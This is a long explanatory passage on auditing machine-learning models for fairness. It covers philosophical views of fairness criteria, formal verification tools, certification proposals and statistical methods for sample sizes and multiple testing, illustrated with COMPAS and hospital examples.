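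Others give examples in which miscalibration seems fair. In Eva's example, an insurer's score overstates the risk of old drivers compared with young ones at one score level and understates it at another, so neither age group does better overall. Hu replies that this balance doesn't help the old drivers whose risk the score overstates. Fleisher imagines a city that gives every house the maximum score for lead paint, because treating a house costs little and missing one with lead could poison a child. Houses with Black owners are more likely to contain lead, so the same score corresponds to different risks, but nobody has been wronged. A defender of calibration could answer that the city has decided to treat every house without estimating any risks.

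### Criteria as evidence

Fleisher concludes from these examples that no statistical criterion is necessary or sufficient for fairness, but that satisfying or violating one can be evidence of fairness or unfairness. Similarly, fingerprints on a weapon are evidence of who committed a murder, even though the murderer may have worn gloves or someone may have stolen the weapon from its innocent owner.

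On this view, an auditor first asks which moral considerations matter in a particular setting and what is known about the people and institutions involved. The auditor then predicts the results of a fair model and compares them with the actual results. How strongly a result counts as evidence depends on how likely a fair model and an unfair model each are to produce it. Suppose nine in ten unfair models would show a certain gap in false positive rates. If only one in ten fair models would show it, finding the gap multiplies the odds that the model is unfair by nine. If nine in ten fair models would also show it because base rates differ, finding it doesn't change the odds.

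The same test result can therefore be stronger evidence about fairness in one setting than in another. Fleisher describes a credit score that people use to judge whether they could repay a loan. A fair score should be calibrated for Black and white users. If their repayment rates differ, a fair score will also have unequal false positive rates, so those unequal rates are not evidence of unfairness. For COMPAS, Fleisher gives more weight to the unequal false positive rates, because they show who is harmed by needless detention. COMPAS's calibration is some evidence that it is fair, but weaker evidence. Training for accuracy alone tends to produce calibration, so an unfair model would probably be calibrated too.

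Passing a fairness test also means less if the developer adjusted the model to pass it. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS could have raised the false positive rate for white defendants to the rate for Black defendants by flagging another 318 white defendants who did not reoffend. This would have closed the gap, but all 805 Black defendants who were wrongly flagged would still have been flagged. Fleisher calls this "news management". An auditor who finds equal rates should therefore ask how the developer achieved them. Some adjustments remove a cause of unfairness, for instance by correcting a score that unrepresentative training data had distorted.

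A rival view, *contextualism*, holds that fairness requires each criterion, but only in certain settings. Its defenders argue, for example, that a programme giving cash to pupils who might drop out must have equal error rates for Black and white pupils. Fleisher replies that a school might deliberately favour Black pupils to redress past injustice. The error rates would then be unequal, but the programme could still be fair if affirmative action can be fair. Someone who did not know the school's aim would still be right to treat the gap as a warning of possible unfairness.

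Contextualism lets an auditor pass or fail a model once the setting has determined the criterion, while under the evidence view a failed test is the start of an investigation. But the evidence view does not define fairness, so two auditors who agree on every number can still reach opposite conclusions if their moral views lead them to expect different things of a fair model. They can at least make the disagreement visible by writing down what they expect before they measure anything.

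### Looking beyond the model

Some critics think the whole debate is misdirected. Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, distinguishes formal fairness, which concerns how a procedure treats people at the moment of decision, from substantive fairness, which concerns whether the decision maintains a social hierarchy. A tool that predicted reoffending perfectly would satisfy both separation and sufficiency, but in ProPublica's data it would have flagged 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants. Green attributes differences like this to past and present discrimination, and argues that detaining people based on such predictions punishes Black communities for conditions that others imposed on them.

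The conflict between definitions causes so much trouble, in this account, because of two facts outside the model. An oppressed group has more of the trait that the model looks for, and the institution punishes people who have it. Green therefore proposes three steps:

1. Ask whether the disparity reflects a social hierarchy, and whether the decision makes that hierarchy worse.
2. Look for reforms that would reduce the disparity itself, such as better access to education and housing, or reduce the harm that follows from a high score.
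3. Ask whether an algorithm would help with those reforms.

Several US jurisdictions have stopped seeking pretrial detention for people charged with minor or non-violent offences, and have seen no increase in reoffending. Such a change reduces the harm of a false positive without altering the model. Green accepts the usual statistical methods if neither question in the first step reveals a problem, but argues that mathematical tests alone can never justify calling an algorithm fair.

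Hedden also thinks the best remedy may lie outside the model, although he would call the perfect tool fair. He compares the tool to a congestion charge that falls hardest on poor drivers. A city could leave the charge unchanged and cut taxes for low earners. He concedes that such remedies are often unavailable. Reparations may be politically impossible, and a company that sells risk scores cannot change sentencing law. He thinks some of those cases give good reason to modify or abandon even a fair algorithm.

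Narayanan, who co-wrote the fairness textbook discussed earlier, now goes further in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025). The paper argues that fairness is a property of a whole decision-making system, including the people who run it, so asking whether an algorithm's statistics are fair is a category error. Even if ProPublica had found no racial gap in COMPAS, it would still be an open question whether a state may jail people for crimes they have not committed.

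A fairness test can distract from the more basic question of whether hiring software works. Vendors advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has allowed an independent audit of whether its product predicts job performance. One video-interview tool gave a candidate a much higher score when journalists digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses to the same video. Random selection satisfies both demographic parity and equalized odds, so an auditor should first check that a model works at all.

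How people use a score can matter more than its statistics. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for bail decisions, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties began releasing more people, while judges in more racially mixed cities changed less. Within each county, Black and white defendants saw similar increases in release. An auditor who examined only the scores and later arrests would have missed this disparity, which appears only in the judges' decisions.

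Narayanan still sees a use for fairness metrics as "at best diagnostics", a view close to Fleisher's. He also credits public scrutiny of disparities with some real changes. Amazon, for example, abandoned a CV-screening tool after finding that it was biased by gender. But many of the worst failures involved people who had no way to challenge a decision. In the Netherlands, an automated system wrongly accused people of welfare fraud, and the resulting scandal led the government to resign in 2021. An auditor looking for that kind of failure would have to test the appeals process as well as the model.

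## Can a model be proved fair?

A mathematical proof can show that a model meets a particular fairness criterion for a particular population. Computer scientists have built tools that search for such proofs automatically. The result depends on which criterion is chosen and on how closely the tool's description of the population matches the people the model will be used on.

### How a fairness proof works

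A verification tool needs the model, a precise criterion and a *population model*, which describes the people in question. The tool returns a proof that the model meets the criterion, a proof that it does not, or no answer if time runs out.

Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, give the example of a hiring rule that offers a job to anyone who attended a top-five college or has more than five years' experience. Their population model is a short program that generates imaginary candidates, half of them men. College rank follows a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 10. Experience follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years and an average of 15 years for men and 10 for women. The fairness criterion is the 80% rule, which requires women to get offers at a rate at least 80% of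 the rate for men.

The rule rejects only candidates who attended a college outside the top five and have five years' experience or less. In this population, 97.7% of candidates attended such a college, and 15.9% of women and 2.3% of men have too little experience. The rule therefore rejects 15.5% of women (0.977 × 0.159) and 2.2% of men (0.977 × 0.023). The ratio of women's offer rate to men's is 0.845/0.978, or 0.86, which proves that the rule meets the criterion.

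Most models are too complicated for this kind of calculation. *Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) introduced FairSquare, the first tool for harder cases. It treats every possible record as a point in a space with one dimension per input. The records that a model flags fill some region of this space, and the flag rate is the probability that a randomly generated record falls inside it. The region may have slanted edges, so FairSquare fills it with non-overlapping boxes, whose probabilities are easy to calculate. The total probability of these boxes is a lower limit on the flag rate. FairSquare also fills the space outside the region with boxes, and one minus their total probability is an upper limit.

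Adding boxes brings the limits closer together, and the tool stops as soon as they show whether the model passes the fairness test. Suppose the tool finds that the hospital's model flags between 30% and 32% of group A and between 16% and 18% of group B. The ratio of the two rates is therefore between 0.50 and 0.60, which proves that the model fails the 80% rule even though the exact rates are still unknown.

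Albarghouthi and colleagues tested FairSquare on 13 small models that predict whether someone earns over $50,000. To pass, a model had to predict a high income for women at more than 85% of the rate for men. The researchers paired each model with three different models of the population, which made 39 problems. FairSquare solved 32 of them, proving the model fair in 21 and unfair in 11, and ran out of time on the other seven. The largest neural networks in the test had only two hidden units, the small calculations that a network combines.

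### Larger models

Bastani and colleagues' tool, VeriFair, can handle much larger models because it does not analyse their internal structure. It generates random people from the population model, runs the model being tested on each one and counts the results. It keeps sampling until the chance that its verdict is wrong falls below a limit the user sets. Standard formulas for sampling error assume the sample size is fixed in advance, so VeriFair uses formulas that remain valid however often it checks whether to stop.

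With the chance of error limited to one in ten billion, VeriFair solved each of FairSquare's 39 problems in under 200 seconds. Bastani and colleagues also tried it on a neural network that recognises sketches of dogs, using other networks to generate the sketches. The classifier and a generator together had about 16 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Equal opportunity, the criterion tested, required the network to recognise dogs drawn outside the United States nearly as often as those drawn inside it. VeriFair took about ten minutes and 28,000 sketches to determine whether the network met this criterion. Allowing an error chance of one in 100,000 would have halved the number of sketches.

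*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (2021) reports a faster method that took less than a second on each network FairSquare could not analyze. However, the comparison used data in which each of a person's characteristics was generated independently of the others, so a network could fail the fairness test only by using the protected characteristic directly.

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, provide limits that are certain to hold, unlike VeriFair's. Their method works as follows:

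1. Start with one box that contains every possible record.
2. Calculate limits on the network's output that hold for every record in the box. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, where a is between 1 and 2 and b is between 0 and 1, its output is between 1 and 4.
3. If the limits show that the network flags every record in the box, add the box's probability to the lower limit on the flag rate. If they show that it flags none, subtract the probability from the upper limit.
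4. Otherwise, split the box and repeat the process on each part. Smaller boxes give tighter limits.

Boetius and colleagues' tool took under a minute on problems that FairSquare could not solve in 15 minutes. But the general problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle, for which nobody knows a fast method. The researchers therefore published a harder set of test problems, with increasing numbers of inputs, to find where their tool fails.

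Several tools instead try to prove that a model would pass a swap test on every possible record, which requires no population model. They can compare two copies of a network whose inputs differ only in the protected characteristic and search for a record on which the copies disagree. *FairQuant* (2024) calculates the percentage of possible inputs that provably pass or fail. Many of these inputs describe nobody, so this is not a percentage of people. *NNV3* (2026) checks one person at a time, and certified 87% to 89% of the people it tested from a census dataset in under a second each. It cannot yet verify group criteria.

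The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) reports that exact methods still scale poorly. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) found that the number of possible paths through a network quickly becomes too large to check. Boetius and colleagues also object to the criterion itself, because a network that never receives the protected characteristic passes automatically.

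Research on certifying large language models uses sampling. *Lumos* (2025) describes a method for running swap tests on prompts. It adds the same random opening text to each version of a prompt and uses a separate classifier to check whether the answers are equivalent. The certificate covers only prompts generated this way, and it can be wrong if the classifier is. *COFT* (2026), which offers statistical guarantees for each step of a language model's output, warns users not to mistake them for "total immunity from bias".

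### What the proof takes for granted

A proof about group rates holds only for the population model it used. In the hiring example, changing women's average experience by two years reverses the verdict on the same hiring rule.

| Women's average experience | Women who get an offer | Ratio to men's offer rate | 80% rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 84.5% | 0.86 | Pass |
| 9 years | 79.3% | 0.81 | Pass |
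| 8 years | 73.2% | 0.75 | Fail |

If the women who apply average eight years of experience, the proof that assumes an average of ten is still valid, but the employer will break the 80% rule. The original population model also unrealistically gives about 2% of women less than zero years of experience. A verification tool cannot detect such errors. VeriFair's one-in-ten-billion chance of error covers only bad luck in sampling from the population model, not mistakes in the model.

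The same thing happened with FairSquare's test problems, where seven of the 13 models passed under the first of three population models and failed under the other two. The first population model generated every characteristic independently, so nothing else in a person's record was related to their sex. The other two included such relationships, and several decision trees failed under them even though they didn't use sex as an input. Albarghouthi and colleagues used the first population model only as a baseline, but a developer who wanted a certificate could choose it to get a pass.

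Bastani and colleagues suggest fitting the population model to data, but the model then inherits any selection bias or label bias in that data. If the model counted the 100 undiagnosed patients in the hospital's group B as healthy, a tool could prove that the true positive rate is 80% in both groups when it is really 45% in group B.

The verdict also depends on how large a gap the criterion allows. The sketch classifier recognised foreign sketches of dogs about 59% as often as American ones, a shortfall of about 41%. VeriFair therefore classified it as unfair when the permitted shortfall was 40% and fair when it was 42%. When the limit was 41%, almost exactly the actual shortfall, VeriFair had not reached a verdict after 96 hours. A proof cannot establish which limit is right, so someone has to choose it on other grounds.

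### Why no finite list of criteria is enough

A certifier could require many criteria if one is too narrow, but Smola and Smola proved that no finite list of criteria can certify fairness if fairness means that the groups' data do not differ in any way.

For example, suppose everyone in group A scores 0.5, while half of group B scores 0.2 and the other half 0.8. Both groups average 0.5, so the scores pass a test that compares averages. But a threshold of 0.6 flags nobody in group A and half of group B. The certifier could add a second test, equal flag rates at 0.6, but a different set of scores can pass both. Suppose half of group A scores 0.3 and half 0.7, while half of group B scores 0.3, a quarter 0.6 and a quarter 0.8. The averages are equal, and a threshold of 0.6 flags half of each group. But a threshold of 0.75 flags nobody in group A and a quarter of group B.

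The general proof represents the difference between two groups as an arrow, and each fairness criterion as a measurement of that arrow along one direction. If you measure only how far an arrow points north and east, you will miss one that points straight up. In ordinary space, a third measurement would be enough. But data that can take infinitely many values can differ in infinitely many directions, so any finite list of criteria leaves some directions unchecked.

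Formally, each criterion compares the average of some quantity c(X) in the two groups, where X is a person's record. For demographic parity, c(X) is 1 if the model flags the person and 0 if it does not. Smola and Smola use a function called a kernel to represent each group's data as a vector. Let δ be the difference between the two groups' vectors, and let v be the vector that represents c. Then

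E[c(X) | G = A] − E[c(X) | G = B] = ⟨v, δ⟩

The right side is a dot product, which is zero when the vectors are perpendicular, so the groups pass the test exactly when v is perpendicular to δ. By the theorem, if the groups' data differ but the groups pass every test on a list v₁, …, vₘ, they fail some other test that is perpendicular to all of those.

The proof uses a kernel that gives different distributions different vectors, so δ is not zero. The test v = δ/‖δ‖, where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ, points in the same direction as δ. It is perpendicular to every test on the list because δ is, but its result is ⟨v, δ⟩ = ‖δ‖, which is greater than zero. Unlike the conflicts between pairs of definitions, this holds even when base rates are equal. The same argument, with a different δ, covers criteria that involve outcomes, such as equalized odds.

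Longer lists do help. For groups that pass every test on a list, ‖δ‖ is the largest gap that any further test of a standard size could reveal, and Smola and Smola call it the *residual unfairness*. The best tests to include are the directions in which the records of both groups combined vary most. If λⱼ is the variance in the jth of these directions, the worst-case residual after the best m tests is

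R × (λₘ₊₁)ʳ

R limits the overall size of the difference, and r limits how much of it can lie in directions with little variance. If λⱼ shrinks in proportion to 1/jᵅ, the worst case shrinks in proportion to 1/mᵅʳ. An r of 1/2 is valid for any two groups. If r is 1/2 and α is 2, doubling the number of tests halves the worst case, but no finite number of tests reduces it to zero.

Smola and Smola also measured how much of the difference the best tests miss in real data. To leave only 10% of the squared length of δ undetected (32% of its length), they needed two tests for Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data, 12 for men and women in a census dataset, and 30 for white and non-white Californians in another. Even after they matched the groups so that every input had the same average in both, a statistical test could tell the groups apart in all three datasets.

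### How far the theorem reaches

Under the theorem, any difference between the groups' data counts as possible unfairness. Men and women differ in average height, so a test that compares average heights will find a difference, whatever the hospital's model does. The extra test constructed in the proof depends only on the groups' records and may concern something the model never uses. Smola and Smola acknowledge that whether such a difference matters for a decision depends on the application. In Hedden's coin example, the rooms contain different coins, so the theorem guarantees that some comparison between the rooms will reveal a difference, even though the predictor treats nobody unfairly.

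The theorem also allows proofs of narrower properties. One comparison of flag rates shows whether a model satisfies demographic parity, and two show whether it satisfies equalized odds. COMPAS scores have only ten possible values, so comparing the share of each group at nine of them shows whether the groups have the same distribution of scores. A complete list of tests for whole records would also be finite, but it would be far too long to use, because even a record with just 20 yes-or-no entries has over a million possible values.

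Passing 12 tests, or 1,200, therefore does not prove that the groups are alike in every respect that could matter. A proof that the model meets one of the criteria is still valid, and the theorem does not show that the model is unfair or that the tests were pointless. Smola and Smola recommend choosing criteria deliberately for the people a model affects, because a developer who follows a checklist blindly may give up accuracy to satisfy criteria that matter little to those people.

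### Certifying against a chosen definition

In an undated white paper, the Austrian research centre Know-Center builds a certification process around the choice of fairness definition. It argues that a certifier should never call an application simply "fair", only "fair in the following sense", with a clear explanation of the definition used.

Under Know-Center's proposal, the developer chooses a fairness definition for the specific application, considering which groups might be treated unfairly, where the application will be used, what the law requires and how fair the existing process is. The certifier reviews whether the definition makes sense, checks the application against it and writes a report that users can understand.

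A developer could choose whichever definition its model already meets. The hospital, for example, could choose equalized odds and leave out predictive parity, which its model fails. The certifier's review guards against this, but it involves moral judgement, so two competent certifiers might disagree. Because the definition is published, outsiders can at least see what the certificate leaves out.

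*Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers justify their choices in an *assurance case*, a structured argument that links a claim to the evidence for it so that others can review and challenge each step. The method comes from safety engineering. The paper applies it to a system that helps doctors predict which patients with type 2 diabetes will develop high blood pressure. The argument covers the system from design to use and considers fairness to doctors as well as patients.

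A formal proof could be one piece of evidence in such a case. The developer would also need evidence that the population model resembles the clinic's patients, and reasons to think the proved criterion matters to them. If the clinic's mix of patients later changed, the proof would still be valid, but the developer would have to revise the case for relying on it.

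## How much data does it take to find a disparity or rule one out?

An auditor who sees only a sample of patients can only estimate a model's error rates. The hospital's tables show a true positive rate of 80% in both groups, based on 300 sick patients in group A and 100 in group B. If these are random samples from a larger population, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups extends about nine percentage points either side of zero. (Across many samples, 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference.) The tables are therefore compatible with a model that finds 80% of sick patients in group A and 72% in group B.

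### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equal"

A statistical test starts from a *null hypothesis*, such as "the model finds the same share of sick patients in both groups", and rejects it only if the data would be surprising if it were true. The *significance level*, usually 5%, is the chance of rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. *Power* is the chance of rejecting it when there is a real gap of a given size. A test with low power usually fails to detect a gap of that size even when one exists.

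Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients in each of two groups, and a model finds 80% of the sick patients in one group and 70% in the other. An auditor examines 200 patients from each group, about 20 of whom are sick. A significance test comparing the two detection rates would have a power of about 11%, so the auditor would find no significant difference in roughly eight audits out of nine, even though the model misses sick patients in the second group 1.5 times as often as in the first.

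An audit may find no disparity because none exists, because it examined the wrong features or because a group was too small. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) note in *KAISEN* that the output looks the same in all three cases. They audited models for 16 diseases on synthetic patient data. Error rates differed between age groups by 11 percentage points on average, and the gap was not significant for any disease. But the smallest age group had only about 30 sick patients, too few to reliably detect a gap of less than 33 points. Racial groups differed by 27 points, and the gap was significant for 11 diseases. Patients who could reliably afford food and those who could not differed by only 19 points, but that gap was significant for all 16 diseases. The smallest racial group had about nine sick patients, while the smaller of the two food groups had 123.

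### Who has to prove what

The choice of null hypothesis determines who bears the burden of proof. A model passes by default if the null hypothesis is that it is fair, but if the null hypothesis is that the disparity exceeds some tolerance, the model fails until someone shows that the disparity is smaller.

With a tolerance of five points, the hospital's true positive rates pass the first test and fail the second. The interval from −9 to +9 includes zero, so an auditor cannot reject the hypothesis that the rates are equal. It also includes gaps larger than five points, so the auditor cannot reject the hypothesis that the disparity is excessive. A sample of 400 sick patients is too small to show either that the rates differ or that the gap is within the tolerance.

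Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, consider the first approach suitable for outside auditors, who want to conclude that a model is unfair. A developer who wants to conclude that its own model is fair should reverse the hypotheses. Statisticians call this an *equivalence test*, and the model passes only if the whole confidence interval lies within the tolerance. Singh and colleagues suggest that an auditor might base the tolerance on the disparity that existed before the model, for instance under the usual standard of care.

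Himmelreich and colleagues call the two approaches the optimist's and the pessimist's, and apply them to a minimum accuracy that every group must get. Suppose a model is correct for 80% of a group of 50 people. The optimist passes the model if the required minimum is 89% or lower, because the data cannot rule out an accuracy that high. The pessimist passes it only if the minimum is 71% or lower. For a group of 5,000, both limits are within one percentage point of 80%.

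The optimist's approach can reward developers for having little data on a group, since they are then unlikely to fail. Himmelreich and colleagues looked for this effect by training models on increasing amounts of data about the group that limited the result. The optimist's limit tended to rise, as did the models' accuracy. This is somewhat reassuring about training data, but extra test data does not improve a model, so a developer who expects a bad result still has a reason not to collect it.

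### Calculating the sample size

Singh and colleagues give a formula for the total number of people an audit needs:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (σ²₍A₎/p + σ²₍B₎/(1 − p)) / (τ − U)²

Here p is the share of the sample in group A, τ is the real gap and U is the tolerated gap. For a significance level of 5%, z₁ is 1.96, and for a power of 80%, z₂ is 0.84. Each σ² measures how much a group's rate varies by chance. For the true positive rate, σ² is TPR × (1 − TPR) divided by the base rate, because only people with the disease count toward that rate.

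For true positive rates of 80% and 70%, a base rate of 10% and no tolerance, the calculation has three steps:

1. Find the variances. These are 0.8 × 0.2/0.1 = 1.6 for group A and 0.7 × 0.3/0.1 = 2.1 for group B.
2. Divide by the groups' shares of the sample. With equal groups, 1.6/0.5 + 2.1/0.5 = 7.4.
3. Multiply by (1.96 + 0.84)² and divide by 0.1². The result is about 5,800 patients.

If group B makes up only 5% of a random sample, the second step gives 1.6/0.95 + 2.1/0.05 = 43.7, and the audit needs about 34,000 patients. Only 1,700 of them belong to group B, and 170 of those are sick. An auditor who can recruit patients by group should therefore include a much larger share of group B than a random sample would. The best split for this example is 47% from group A and 53% from group B, but equal groups are almost as good.

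Smaller gaps need much larger samples. The table keeps group A's true positive rate at 80% and changes group B's.

| Real gap | Patients needed, equal groups | Patients needed, group B is 5% of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 5,800 | 34,000 |
| 5 points | 22,000 | 123,000 |
| 2 points | 130,000 | 706,000 |
| 1 point | 512,000 | 2.7 million |

Detecting a gap half as large takes roughly four times as many patients. Allowing a tolerance also increases the sample needed, because the sample size depends on the difference between the real gap and the tolerated one. To show that a gap of 10 points exceeds a tolerance of five, the auditor needs about 23,000 patients in equal groups, compared with 5,800 to show that it exceeds zero.

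The same formula gives the sample size for an equivalence test. Suppose a developer wants to show that group B's true positive rate is less than five percentage points below group A's. If both rates are actually 80%, the test requires about 20,000 patients, split equally between the groups. It requires about 58,000 if the real gap is two points and about 540,000 if it is four. A model can therefore meet the requirement and still fail the test because the developer has too little data. No sample is large enough to show that there is no gap at all, because small gaps remain possible with any finite sample. An audit can show at most that a disparity is probably smaller than some stated amount.

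These numbers are approximate because an auditor has to guess the rates before measuring them, perhaps from a small pilot study. The formula also assumes that the sample is random and the recorded outcomes are correct. If the patients who agree to take part differ from those who refuse, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not correct for that difference.

### How characteristics multiply into small groups

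With n yes-or-no characteristics, there are 2ⁿ intersectional groups, and the number grows faster when characteristics have more than two values. Himmelreich and colleagues describe a European audit with three yes-or-no characteristics, three categories of gender, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, which makes 2,592 groups (2³ × 3 × 9 × 12) before counting age. If an auditor divided 34,000 patients evenly among them, each group would have about 13 patients, only one or two of whom would have a disease with a base rate of 10%. Real populations are less evenly divided, and the COMPAS data that Himmelreich and colleagues used included only six Native American men aged 25 to 45.

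If a group is too small, no result can reveal a disparity. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) calculated this limit for refusal rates in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*. If a model refuses 30% of people overall, it must refuse at least six members of a group of ten before their test counts the group as disadvantaged. If it refuses half of everyone, it must refuse at least nine of the ten. If it refuses 90%, the group needs at least 35 members, and the model must refuse all of them. A model that treated the group like everyone else would refuse all 35 with probability 0.9³⁵, or about 2.5%, which is the usual cutoff for one side of a 5% test. With 34 members, even refusing all of them would not be unlikely enough for the test to detect a disparity.

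Ferrara and colleagues use ordinary confidence intervals for large groups. For small ones, they start by treating all possible proportions as equally plausible, update on the observed counts and calculate the range that contains 95% of the resulting probability. They compared this method with the common rule of reporting a violation when flag rates differ by more than 10 points. They split the COMPAS data into training and test sets at random 20 times. For one small group, the 10-point rule reported a violation in about half of the splits, while their method never did. In census data, their method also detected real gaps in large groups that were below the 10-point threshold. However, it tests for any departure from equality, so in a large enough group it will report a gap too small to matter. An auditor can avoid this by combining the interval with a tolerance for small gaps.

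Gaps in true positive rates are harder to detect, because only group members with the outcome count. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) used simulated data in which a model found 85% of people with the outcome in a large reference group and 70% in the smaller groups. The test detected this 15-point gap in about 9% of runs when a group had five people with the outcome, 52% when it had 30 and 95% when it had 120. If 10% of a group has the outcome, the group needs about 1,200 members to include 120 such people. In a related simulation, the test flagged about 7% of fair groups, so with only five people with the outcome, it could hardly tell an unfair group from a fair one.

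*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends calling groups too small to test "unresolved" and reporting their size, their measured gap and the smallest gap the test could have detected. If someone suspects harm in such a group, the paper advises looking at other evidence, such as the features the model uses, how the protected characteristic could affect the outcome, and how the institution makes decisions in practice. For example, a hospital could check whether a model relies on a measurement known to be unreliable for that group, which does not require a large sample.

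### Testing many groups at once

An auditor who tests 50 groups at the 5% level will get an average of 2.5 false alarms, even if the model treats all the groups alike. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 50 tests must reach the 0.1% level. In the earlier example, this raises the number of patients needed for a single comparison from 5,800 to about 12,600.

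Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed a less wasteful method, which takes into account that groups such as "women" and "women under 25" overlap. It calculates bounds on the disparities of all groups together:

1. Draw a new sample of the same size from the audit data, allowing the same person to appear more than once.
2. For each group, calculate how far its disparity in the new sample is from its disparity in the original data, and rescale the difference to allow for the group's size.
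3. Keep the largest of these differences.
4. Repeat this hundreds of times. The value that 95% of the largest differences stay below sets the margin of error for every group.

With enough data, there is a 95% chance that all the bounds hold at once, so the auditor can look at any group afterwards without a further correction. The method also works for some infinite collections of groups, such as every possible age range. It is less reliable with small samples. In one simulation with 100 data points, bounds that were meant to all hold 90% of the time did so 84% of the time. Small samples also make it hard to certify groups that deserve it. With a version of the method adjusted for small groups, 15% of deserving groups could be certified with 100 data points, compared with 74% with 1,600.

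Cherian and Candès argue that wrongly certifying a group is worse than wrongly raising an alarm about one. So they limit the chance of making any false certification, but for alarms they limit only the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of alarms that are false. To keep this rate at 10%, an auditor calculates a p-value for each group, which is the chance of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the group's real gap were equal to the tolerance. The auditor then sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no more than 10% × its position ÷ the number of groups, and raises an alarm for every group up to and including that one.

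Cherian and Candès used this procedure on the COMPAS data to look for combinations of race, sex and age with false positive rates more than five percentage points above average. They reported such rates for nearly every group under 25, so the problem affected young defendants generally as well as Black defendants. For positive predictive value, they certified with 90% confidence that flagged Black defendants were at least 1.87 points more likely to reoffend than flagged white defendants, which supports Northpointe's defence of the tool. But they also found that flags were less reliable than average for women, particularly white women under 25. These guarantees cover only sampling error, not mistakes in the data such as the one that inflated the number of reoffenders in ProPublica's dataset.

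### Checking results as they arrive

Testing repeatedly as data accumulates also raises the chance of a false alarm. An auditor who tests a fair model at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches of patients has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm. Waiting for the full sample avoids this, but a harmful model would stay in use in the meantime.

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) instead treats an audit as a series of bets against the hypothesis that the model is fair. For example, an auditor might start with $1 and suspect that the hospital's model flags group A more often than group B. The auditor repeatedly draws one patient from each group and stakes 40% of the money. The money grows by 40% if the model flags only the patient from group A, shrinks by 40% if it flags only the patient from group B, and otherwise stays the same.

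If the flag rates are equal, wins and losses are equally likely, so the auditor cannot expect to make a profit. By a theorem in probability, the chance of ever reaching $20 is then at most one in 20, however long the betting continues. The auditor can therefore check after every pair and announce a disparity on reaching $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. At the hospital's flag rates of 31% and 17%, reaching $20 would take about 120 pairs on average. Never reaching $20 does not prove that the rates are equal, for the same reason as in an ordinary test.

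*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) uses a sequential method to decide, with as few queries to the model as possible, whether a disparity exceeds a tolerance. An auditor who can see the model's scores can also compare them across groups, but the paper treats these comparisons as proxies for the exact test, because differences in scores between groups may not match the differences in decisions.

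### Borrowing data from other groups

An auditor can also get more stable estimates by pooling groups. The crude way is to merge small groups into larger ones, but this can hide the disparity the auditor is looking for. In the earlier example, the model flagged half of all women, but this overall rate hid the fact that it flagged every white woman and no Black women.

Hierarchical models merge groups only partly, by moving each group's estimate towards the average. Suppose a diagnostic model finds five of the ten sick patients in a small group, and 80% of sick patients overall. If the auditor gives the overall rate the same weight as 20 patients, the group's estimate becomes (5 + 0.8 × 20)/30, or 70%. Across many groups, such estimates are usually closer to the truth, because extreme results in small groups are often due to chance. But the method assumes that the small group resembles the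 others, which is what an audit is supposed to check. If the true rate for this group is 50%, the pooled estimate is 20 percentage points too high. An auditor who pools should therefore report the unpooled figures as well.

### When group membership is missing

All these methods assume the auditor knows each person's group. Singh and colleagues' formula does not account for missing or incorrect group data, so they name this as an important problem for future work.

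Suppose the hospital has not recorded which group 40 of its 400 sick patients belong to. The model finds 216 of the 270 sick patients known to be in group A, 72 of the 90 known to be in group B and 32 of the 40 whose group is unknown, which is 80% in each case. If the 32 it found all belong to group A and the eight it missed all belong to group B, the true positive rates are 82% for group A and 73% for group B. If the reverse is true, they are 78% and 85%. The gap could therefore be anywhere from about nine points against group B to about seven points against group A. If the group were unknown for 120 patients, and the model still found 80% in each category, the gap could be anywhere from 27 points against group B to 20 points against group A.

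This uncertainty is separate from sampling error. A hospital with a hundred times as many patients but the same share of missing entries would get the same range. A hospital can narrow the range only by finding out which groups the patients with missing entries belong to or by assuming, for example, that they are like the others in their group.

Auditors often infer group membership from names or addresses, which also requires an assumption. Suppose software assigns 100 sick patients to each of two groups, A and B, and is wrong about 20 in each. The model detects the illness in 78 of the patients assigned to A and 72 of those assigned to B, a gap of six percentage points. If the software's mistakes are unrelated to whether the model detects a patient's illness, they make the gap look smaller than it is. The true detection rates are then 80% and 70%, since 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 70 = 78 and 0.2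 × 80 + 0.8 × 70 = 72.

Without that assumption, the real gap could be anything from 46 points against group B to 34 points against group A. At one extreme, the model missed all 20 group B patients whom the software put in group A, and found all 20 group A patients whom it put in group B. The real rates would then be 98% for group A and 52% for group B. At the other extreme, they would be 58% for group A and 92% for group B.

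The assumption can easily be wrong. Software that uses addresses will tend to misclassify people who live mainly among members of another group. These people may also have different access to doctors than the rest of their group, and so different medical records. The hospital could test the assumption by asking a random sample of patients which group they belong to, then comparing the share of sick patients the model finds among those the software classified correctly with the share it finds among those the software misclassified.

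## Does an audit result hold for the model that is deployed?

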